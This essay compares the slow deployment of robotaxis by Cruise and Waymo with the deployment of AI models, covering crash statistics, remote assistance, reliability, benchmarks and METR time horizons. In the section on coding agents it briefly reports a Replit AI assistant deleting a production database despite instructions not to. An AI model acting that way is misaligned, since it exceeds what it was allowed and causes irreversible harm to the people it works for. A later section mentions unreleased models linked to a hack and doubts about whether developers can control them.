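The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly because it judged the cars unsafe for the public and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise first showed officials a video that ended when the car stopped, before the dragging. Cruise disputed this.

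Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days later and recalled all 950 of its vehicles in November. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, resigned that month. A year later, Cruise admitted to filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi work in December 2024.

The clearest public warning was the restriction on Cruise's fleet, 67 days before the suspension. Driverless miles, permits and the crash comparison all looked favorable for Cruise. Firefighters' complaints were a weaker signal because they also covered Waymo, which kept its permits. No indicator could have shown how Cruise would deal with regulators after a serious crash, and its dealings with them did as much damage as the crash.

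### How often the cars need help

In November 2023, after the suspension, The New York Times reported that Cruise staff had intervened to help its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers for each vehicle. Vogt replied that the cars got remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, and that it was hardly worth reducing this further. An outsider who had known the rate that summer might have doubted that Cruise could profitably run thousands of cars, but nobody outside the company knew it then.

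California now collects similar data. According to Hubbard, Waymo's remote team helped its cars during 161,824 stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles and about 4 per 100 rides.

Taken literally, these figures mean that Cruise's cars needed help 40 to 80 times as often. The real gap is probably smaller, because the Cruise figure seems to include requests that the car made while still moving, while the Californian figure counts stops. Staffing levels also suggest that Cruise's cars needed more help. According to Senator Ed Markey, who was investigating the industry, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty in early 2026. Its fleet was roughly 3,000 cars, so there was about one agent for every 43 cars. Cruise had 1.5 workers per car, but that included people doing other jobs, so this comparison isn't exact either.

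Waymo's rate of remote help per mile was the same in the second and third quarters. If it stays flat, remote help will grow in proportion to mileage, including empty miles that earn nothing. The rate is close to the measure Brooks wanted, and a fall would be a good sign that Waymo could expand cheaply, but two quarters are too few to show a trend.

The rate also doesn't measure whether the help was correct. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent for help. The agent wrongly answered that the bus's signals were off, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to federal investigators. Nobody was hurt.

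### How many miles it takes to show safety

Crash records seem the most direct evidence that a company is ready to expand. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how much driving such evidence would require. Suppose human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be:

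P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

We can claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers only if this chance is no more than 5%. Solving for *n* gives ln(20)/*r*, or about 3/*r*, the same rule as for the nuScenes recordings. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate Kalra and Paddock used, the fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death.

It takes billions of miles to measure an autonomous fleet's death rate to within 20%, or to show that it is 20% lower than the human rate. Injuries and crashes are more common, so measuring their rates takes far fewer miles.

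| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Miles to measure the rate within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. They concluded that companies could not prove safety before launch by test driving alone.

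*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reported that Waymo's cars drove 65,000 driverless miles near Phoenix between January 2019 and the end of September 2020, with one collision. At the 95% level, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one collision every 12,000 miles and one every 2.6 million. When Waymo opened to the public in October 2020, its driverless record was therefore almost no evidence of how safe the cars were.

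Waymo relied on other evidence. The same paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in 2019 with trained operators. Whenever an operator took over, engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise, and more than 99.9% of these simulations ended without contact. In total, there were 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. None would have been likely to cause severe injuries, and nearly all involved a mistake by another road user. But all the authors worked for Waymo, the simulations used Waymo's models of how people react, and the paper came out after the launch.

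By June 2026 Waymo had 271.3 million driverless miles, close to RAND's first threshold. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports a 2024 death rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles, which lowers the threshold to 250 million. The threshold assumes no deaths, but in January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Counting that death against Waymo raises the threshold to about 395 million miles. Leaving it out is reasonable for judging fault, but human death rates include such crashes.

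### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are common enough for a useful comparison. In September 2026, Waymo reported that over about 270 million miles, its cars had been in 93% fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have been over the same distance, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. It also claims 94% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or worse.

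The uncertainty is larger for serious injuries because they are rare. Waymo staff compared the first 56.7 million miles with human driving and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. More miles narrow the interval. For example, if Waymo's cars had been in five such crashes where people would have had 83, the reduction would be 94% and the interval would run from about 86% to 98%, treating the human figure as exact.

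The human benchmark is the weak point, however. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury-causing crashes, or about 3.1 per million miles, so its estimate of the human rate must be higher than 3.1. RAND's national rate was 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, about a quarter of that. The two rates are measured differently, and city streets are more dangerous per mile than the national average, which includes freeways. Still, the benchmark, which Waymo's researchers chose, has a large effect on the result.

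Scanlon and colleagues, who also work for Waymo, describe how much the human crash rate can vary within one city. They cite a study of an early driverless service in San Francisco that started in areas where human drivers had a below-average crash rate. After the commercial launch, the cars drove mostly in busier areas, where the human benchmark was over 30% higher than the county's. Comparing the cars with the county average would have overstated their safety relative to human drivers at first and understated it later.

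Outside researchers have found smaller but still large reductions. The insurer-funded IIHS compared Waymo's cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer that caused injury or death. The drop in injuries is partly because Waymo's cars sometimes drive with no one inside to injure. Waymo was at fault in 8% of the crashes serious enough to report to police, and fault was unclear in another 8%.

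The strongest criticism is the lack of public data, which SFCTA argued in 2025 made it unfeasible for city officials to assess safety objectively. Scanlon and colleagues agree that the federal crash reports can't give a crash rate, because companies don't have to include the miles they drove. A California State Assembly paper lists 927 crashes that autonomous vehicle companies reported in twelve months, but that total could reflect dangerous cars or just more cars. Scanlon and colleagues write that, as of December 2025, only one company, their own employer, had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. Crash rates therefore can't yet be used to rank the companies, so they can't indicate which ones will deploy.

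### The 2026 freeway pauses

According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them without paying riders. It first paused this service six months later.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, records two sets of incidents in construction zones. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

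Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* quoted Waymo as expecting to resume the routes "soon". Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, started updating the software on 16 June and told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. But *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return only on 29 July. The earlier date may refer to driving without public riders, since Waymo describes driverless testing as the last step before it offers freeway routes to riders.

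The fix did not solve the problem. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, although the order covered only California. It had offered freeway routes in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

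Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car, so it has gone back to an earlier launch step on those roads. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the order as a change to Waymo's deployment permit, so Waymo, unlike Cruise, kept its service on other streets. The first pause slowed Waymo's growth only briefly, since its California rides reached a record in September. Data on the second pause won't be available until 2027.

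The usual safety figures did not predict the November ban. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, even though it drove 18% more miles. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters that Hubbard could compare. The remote assistance rate hadn't changed. Driving into a construction zone doesn't add to the collision count unless the car hits something, and Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101.

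The recall report, public since July, was a better warning. It showed that Waymo had restricted freeway driving in April, made changes, and seen the same kind of failure a month later. Something similar happened with school buses. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after cars illegally passed stopped buses, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that recall had worked. Most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier investigation had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

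## How far driving resembles other uses of AI

Waymo's cars were still entering closed construction zones six years after the company opened its service to the public. Whether other uses of AI will have problems that last this long depends on what made driving so hard, and people who know both fields disagree about that.

### Why driving might be a good guide

After losing his bets on robotaxis in 2023, Christiano wrote that one of the most important lessons was the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough". He thought people who looked only at academic benchmarks would badly underestimate this gap, as he had. He expected the same gap throughout machine learning but did not claim to know how long it would take to close.

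Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks the gap between demonstration and deployment takes so long to close because each additional "nine" of reliability takes about the same amount of work. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that he had taken a perfect ride in one of Google's cars around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. He calls the work since then a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and reaching 99% takes about as much work again. On this view, if a system fails once in ten attempts but must fail only once in 100,000, a fifth of the work is done.

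Cruise's disengagement figures suggest that the later nines may be even harder. The company's rate improved more than a hundredfold, or over two nines, in the 15 months to September 2016, but only about 23-fold, or 1.4 nines, in the three years from 2017 to 2020. Companies had some choice in what they counted as a disengagement, so this is only a rough check.

Karpathy extends the argument to production software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. He exempts "vibe coding", in which someone lets an AI write a casual program without worrying much about the code. Patel adds that a coding agent works constantly, so even if it made serious mistakes as rarely per action as a human driver, it would make many more of them each year.

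Benchmarks can hide this problem because they measure average performance, while driving and many other uses depend on the worst case, as Alyssa Vance argues in *Humans are very reliable agents*. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the difference for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. One of their twelve measures is consistency. They run each task several times, find the success rate *p*, and average this over all tasks:

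consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

Two AI agents can each solve 50% of their tasks, one by always solving the same half and the other by having an even chance on every task. The first scores 1 for consistency, and a user can learn which jobs to give it, while the second scores 0. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. By comparison, American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

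Gary Marcus made a similar argument in Communications of the ACM about edge cases, the rare situations that a system has not learned to handle. He called it insane to expand robotaxis without solving them, and expected the same trouble in every mission-critical use of machine learning. Cruise's collapse supports his argument, but Waymo's expansion does not, although its cars still meet edge cases and ask remote staff for help with some of them.

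Other comparisons concern expectations or institutions more than reliability. In January 2025, Lee wrote that the AI industry felt much like the self-driving industry in 2018. In *The hype around driverless cars came crashing down in 2018*, Lee (2018) had described a "hype cycle", in which excessive optimism gives way to excessive pessimism before public opinion catches up with reality. The comparison need not be pessimistic, because Waymo opened near Phoenix 22 months after that article and was in 14 cities by September 2026. If AI was at the same point in January 2025 and develops at the same pace, small services would follow by about 2027 and large ones in the early 2030s.

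In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the delay to how the cars learned. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours, but driving took more than two decades because companies could safely expand the cars' use only a little each time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a milder version of this limit for AI agents in areas like customer service, where errors are less serious but still serious enough to make learning on the job difficult.

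Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and ask whether drug testing could become faster. They also cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case of people protecting the status quo against a safer technology.

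The history of autonomous driving supports them only in part. Texas passed its permissive law in 2017, but Waymo did not open there until 2025. Tesla did not apply for a driverless permit in California. The technology seems to have been the main obstacle before the first deployments. Politics mattered more afterwards, in places like New York.

### Why driving might mislead

Christiano also gave reasons not to generalise from driving. Driving depends much more on vigilance than most jobs do, because most minutes are easy and the driver mainly has to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Software engineers can think before they act and test their code, rather than making a long series of snap judgments they can't check. In many jobs, he added, exceptional moments matter more as opportunities than as chances to fail.

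He also rejected the idea that driving is easy and that AI should therefore master it long before it can do engineering or science. Evolution has made humans very good at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so tasks that feel easy to us can be hard for machines. AI could therefore become a good engineer before it becomes a good driver.

He thought one disappointing case should change people's expectations only a little. Suppose a sceptic gave a 10% chance to robotaxis in ten cities by July 2023, and an optimist gave 60%. It didn't happen, an outcome the sceptic had considered 90% likely and the optimist 40%. Someone who had trusted both equally should now raise the probability they give the sceptic's approach from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. That is a noticeable change, but it should count for less in law or programming.

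Christiano also saw more optimism among insiders in AI than in self-driving. The people he knew in self-driving thought that even a 30% chance of self-driving cars in ten cities by July 2023 was too high. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would be as economically important as cheap simulations of any human expert, and the AI researchers he most respected thought that was too low. Their optimism is some evidence of a real difference between the two fields, though he chose whose opinions to count.

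Patel put three more objections to Karpathy. Self-driving companies spent years teaching cars perception and common sense, which today's general models already have to some degree. A car must also react within a fraction of a second using a computer small enough to fit on board, while office work can use much larger models. Finally, running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car.

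Karpathy mostly accepted the last two, saying "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. He was less sure about the first, because language models still make many mistakes. Patel thought moving AI into a new field would be like moving a working robotaxi into a new city. Waymo took eleven years to reach its first city, but in ten later cities the median time from announcement to first riders was ten months. If the analogy is right, new uses of AI should also take months instead of a decade.

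Coding agents then improved much faster than Karpathy had expected. In the October interview he said that agents did not work well enough to replace an intern and would need about a decade to get there. In a February 2026 post reproduced by Simon Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", a change over about two months. He also noticed that his ability to write code by hand was fading, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. Driving had no comparable jump. Waymo took more than a year to go from its first driverless rides near Phoenix to a public service.

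This is strong evidence against using driving to set a timetable for coding. It does not show whether agents can run important systems unsupervised, and Karpathy himself said there were "a number of asterisks". Coding may also be unusual. Tian's *A Data-Driven Explanation* calls coding agents the exception and cites a Stanford finding that few organisations use agents in most other business functions.

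Software can also spread without vehicles, depots or local permits. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, while Waymo gives about half a million rides a week. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people don't necessarily use software once it is available, because they still have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned them around it.

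### Four conditions

Karpathy exempts casual programming from his argument, and Christiano accepts that driving needs extreme reliability, so they disagree mostly about which other tasks resemble driving. Four conditions help determine which ones do.

| Condition | Driving | Chat assistance | Coding agents | Medical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Injury or death | Usually small, but large for some advice | From a failed test to a major data leak | Up to injury or death |
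| Can people undo it? | No | Usually, if the user notices before acting | Usually, until the code or command affects a live system | Often not |
| Who must give permission? | State agencies, and sometimes federal ones | Mostly the user | The owner of the code or system | Regulators, hospitals and often a clinician |
| Cost of each added unit | A car, plus charging, cleaning and support | A little computing | Computing, plus people's time for review | Computing, plus integration and supervision |

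The first two conditions determine how many nines a task needs. Suppose an AI system saves *b* dollars each time it does a task, and a failure costs *L* dollars. Using it without supervision pays only if its failure rate *p* satisfies:

*p* < *b* / *L*

If a task saves $10 and a failure costs $100, the system can fail nearly one time in ten. If a failure costs $1 million, it can fail only once in 100,000 attempts, and by Karpathy's rule that takes five times as much work. If a cheap test catches 99% of those failures before they do harm, the system can fail once in 1,000 attempts, so it needs two fewer nines of reliability. This is why it matters so much that engineers can test code. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, described the opposite situation in the Axios article *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said a car on the road has no refresh button,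 and its maker has to deal with the consequences.

People may demand more reliability than this calculation implies. Semafor attributes Waymo's slow roll-out partly to the public's expectation that AI be nearly perfect. It also cites a 2017 report in which RAND researchers found that releasing driverless cars as soon as they are a little safer than human drivers, rather than waiting for much safer ones, could prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths over three decades.

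### Chat, coding and medicine

The record of autonomous driving should have little influence on what we expect from ordinary chat assistants, because the user reads the answer and decides what to do with it, and these services already have a mass audience. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Missy Cummings, an automation expert who had just worked at the US highway safety agency, drew several lessons from cars for AI in general. But she acknowledged that a language model may produce nonsense, whereas a car can kill someone.

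Chat resembles driver assistance, in which the human remains responsible. Widespread chatbot use doesn't show that AI is ready to work alone, just as GM's Super Cruise mileage doesn't show that its cars are ready to drive themselves. The comparison fails when people rely on chat for something they cannot check, such as whether a symptom is an emergency.

Driving is a poor guide to coding agents when tests and a human reviewer will check their changes, because their errors mostly do little harm and can be reversed. It is a much better guide when agents have direct access to a live system. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Forecasters should therefore treat code that agents write and code that they put into use without review as separate outcomes, just as test miles with a safety driver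 differ from driverless miles.

Medical decisions are the closest of the three to driving. Mistakes can be fatal, unusual patients are edge cases, and regulators have to approve many products. Evidence of safety may not be enough to win public trust. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* argues that strong safety data has not brought robotaxis more of it. The article contrasts them with healthcare, where people have spent 30 years learning to manage the gap between being safe and feeling safe. Forecasts for AI that makes medical decisions alone should therefore take driving's long delays into account, and permission to work without a clinician is probably a better signal of deployment than an exam score.

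But an AI system that drafts diagnoses for doctors to check may save a lot of labour, whereas a robotaxi with a safety driver saves none. Medical AI could therefore spread widely under supervision long before it works alone. Once regulators approve an unsupervised system, it could also expand faster than Waymo did, since adding a hospital would not require a new fleet of vehicles.

### Models that companies hesitate to release

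A new parallel with driving appeared in November 2026. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt the companies can release them safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

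A year earlier, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) had contrasted driving with AI applications that may put capability first and add safety later. That difference now looks smaller, because safety concerns may also delay the release of frontier models that already perform impressively in demonstrations. Limiting a model to the developer's own staff resembles the stage in which Waymo gives driverless rides only to employees.

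The risks of this stage are different, however, because a model can do harm while only its developer is using it, whereas Waymo can keep a car off the road. Mills links unreleased models to several serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson likewise said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

Unreleased models also make progress harder to judge from outside, as Waymo's secret driverless rides did in 2019. Outsiders know that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. But they can't test that model, and its release date may depend more on whether Anthropic can control it than on what it can do.

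## Indicators of AI capability

Outsiders cannot test the models that companies hold back, but they have many published measures of the ones on sale. Judging how well those measures predict requires a clear outcome, and AI has none as clear as a driverless car carrying a passenger. The closest equivalent is when people use a system's work without checking each piece of it, but nobody records when that happens. Coding is the only field with a rough date, since Karpathy thought agents began to work around December 2025, though people still review much of the code.

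### Benchmark scores

A language-model benchmark is usually a fixed list of questions or tasks with known answers, much as nuScenes is a fixed set of recorded scenes. MMLU, one of the best known, is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. The best model in 2020, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but the top score rose less than four points in the next two years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

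Models approached the maximum score faster on newer tests. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, came out in August 2024. Less than two years later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on it. The same model scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates get about 65%. According to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*, every frontier model now scores between 91% and 95% on GPQA Diamond, and Mythos led the next two by less than half a point. Half a point is about one question, and chance alone could move a score at that level by about three points either way.

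Contamination can also inflate scores, because models learn from web text that includes public tests and their answers. In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote new school maths problems to match a popular public set. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, though the strongest models' scores barely fell. MMLU's faulty questions offer another way to check for contamination, because a model scoring well above 93% would have to reproduce wrong answers in the key.

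Benchmark scores therefore rose before coding agents worked, and MMLU scores had nearly stopped rising more than two years before. The scores no longer distinguish the leading firms from one another, they don't show when a system will work in practice, and companies can raise them by training on similar questions. The perception benchmarks used for driving had the same weaknesses.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and has found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. But a high place on the index does not show that a model is good enough to employ. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

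There is a similar gap in software. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench, because of poor quality or broken conventions. The benchmark checks whether the tests pass, but maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards.

### Trials with software developers

A controlled trial can measure directly whether AI speeds up real work. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. AI slowed them by 19%, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* contrasts the slowdown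 with the steep rise in the models' scores.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and its February 2026 results suggested a speedup instead of a slowdown. Developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, and that interval also included no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks where AI would help most.

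These trials resemble the comparisons of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. They are hard to game and measure something close to the outcome people care about, but their results come late. Coding agents changed more between December 2025 and February 2026 than a trial could have tracked. A trial of one set of tools also can't rank the companies. The most useful finding for a forecaster is probably that the developers misjudged their own speed, since many claims about AI's benefits rest on people's estimates of their own gains.

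### How METR measures time horizons

A benchmark with a maximum score of 100% can't track progress for long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, instead proposed measuring an AI system's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. Each AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on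 a task that takes people time *t* is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when *t* = *h*, and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours, though agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon may still be unable to do some work that takes an employee five hours, because METR compares agents with capable newcomers, such as freelancers who have never seen the project, rather than with people who know it well.

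| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR's first paper found a doubling time of about seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a fitted doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

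### What the horizons predicted

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that this already looked much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 129 days, it would reach about 61 hours by early December, well above her 80th percentile. People who extrapolated Waymo's rides in 2024 overshot by a factor of eight, so forecasts of exponential growth can be too low or too high.

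METR's original tasks can't determine the current time horizon. METR (2026) enlarged the set in January and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier intervals. METR (2026) said in a progress report the next month that even the larger set was nearly saturated, and since May it has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% interval for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, with an estimate of about 6.5 hours, so the measure could not clearly separate the two companies.

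Miles per disengagement is the closest driving measure to a time horizon, since both measure how far a system usually gets before it fails. Both have the same problem at the top of the range, where they depend on a handful of data points. METR had few very long tasks, and the best cars had few disengagements. AutoX, for example, had two in 2020.

Critics have tested how much the results depend on METR's choices. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error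 in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single figure, as was also true of Waymo's and Cruise's disengagement data up to 2020.

The horizon rose steadily for years before December 2025, so it did move first. But it did not predict the date, because nothing in the curve showed that coding agents would become useful at five hours. Similarly, nothing in Waymo's disengagement data showed that it would be ready to open at 13,000 miles per disengagement.

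The sharpest criticism of METR's horizons is that they overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80% success, while the internal data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, a gap of 133 and 177 times. Part of the gap comes from comparing the companies with the best model anywhere, and matching the models cuts it to 33 and 41 times. Naam also got the 26.7 hours by converting ECI scores into hours, which METR did not do. But METR also says agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

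Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

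### Ten steps in a row

A 50% success rate is a sensible threshold for measuring capability, but it is too low for operating a system. If a job has ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

| Success on each step | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
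| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

If we count each mile as a step, Waymo's 2020 rate of one disengagement per 29,945 miles is a 99.997% success rate per step, or one disengagement in about 3,000 ten-mile trips. A driverless service needs to be more reliable than that. American drivers have roughly one reported injury every 1.3 million miles, or one in 130,000 such trips.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many additional, very short tasks, but the fitted curve gives a rough estimate. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, so *k* is about 0.6 and the curve would cross 99% at about 20 seconds. This extrapolates far beyond the data, so the true figure could be very different. Still, it shows that a model can have a 12-hour 50% horizon without being a reliable assistant.

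The table understates the chance of success for some kinds of work because failures aren't independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If all ten steps are the same kind of task, the chance of completing them all is therefore about one in three.

Checking each step also helps. If a test catches every failure and the agent can try each step up to five times, a step with a 50% chance of success per attempt succeeds 97% of the time, and ten such steps in a row succeed 73% of the time.

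### Research ability

AI companies particularly care whether their systems can do AI research, because that would speed up everything else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure this. METR staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

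The main estimate, from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, is that the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

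Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. Newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders were in a similar position during Waymo's secret driverless rides in 2019, but this time METR was allowed to disclose that important evidence was missing.

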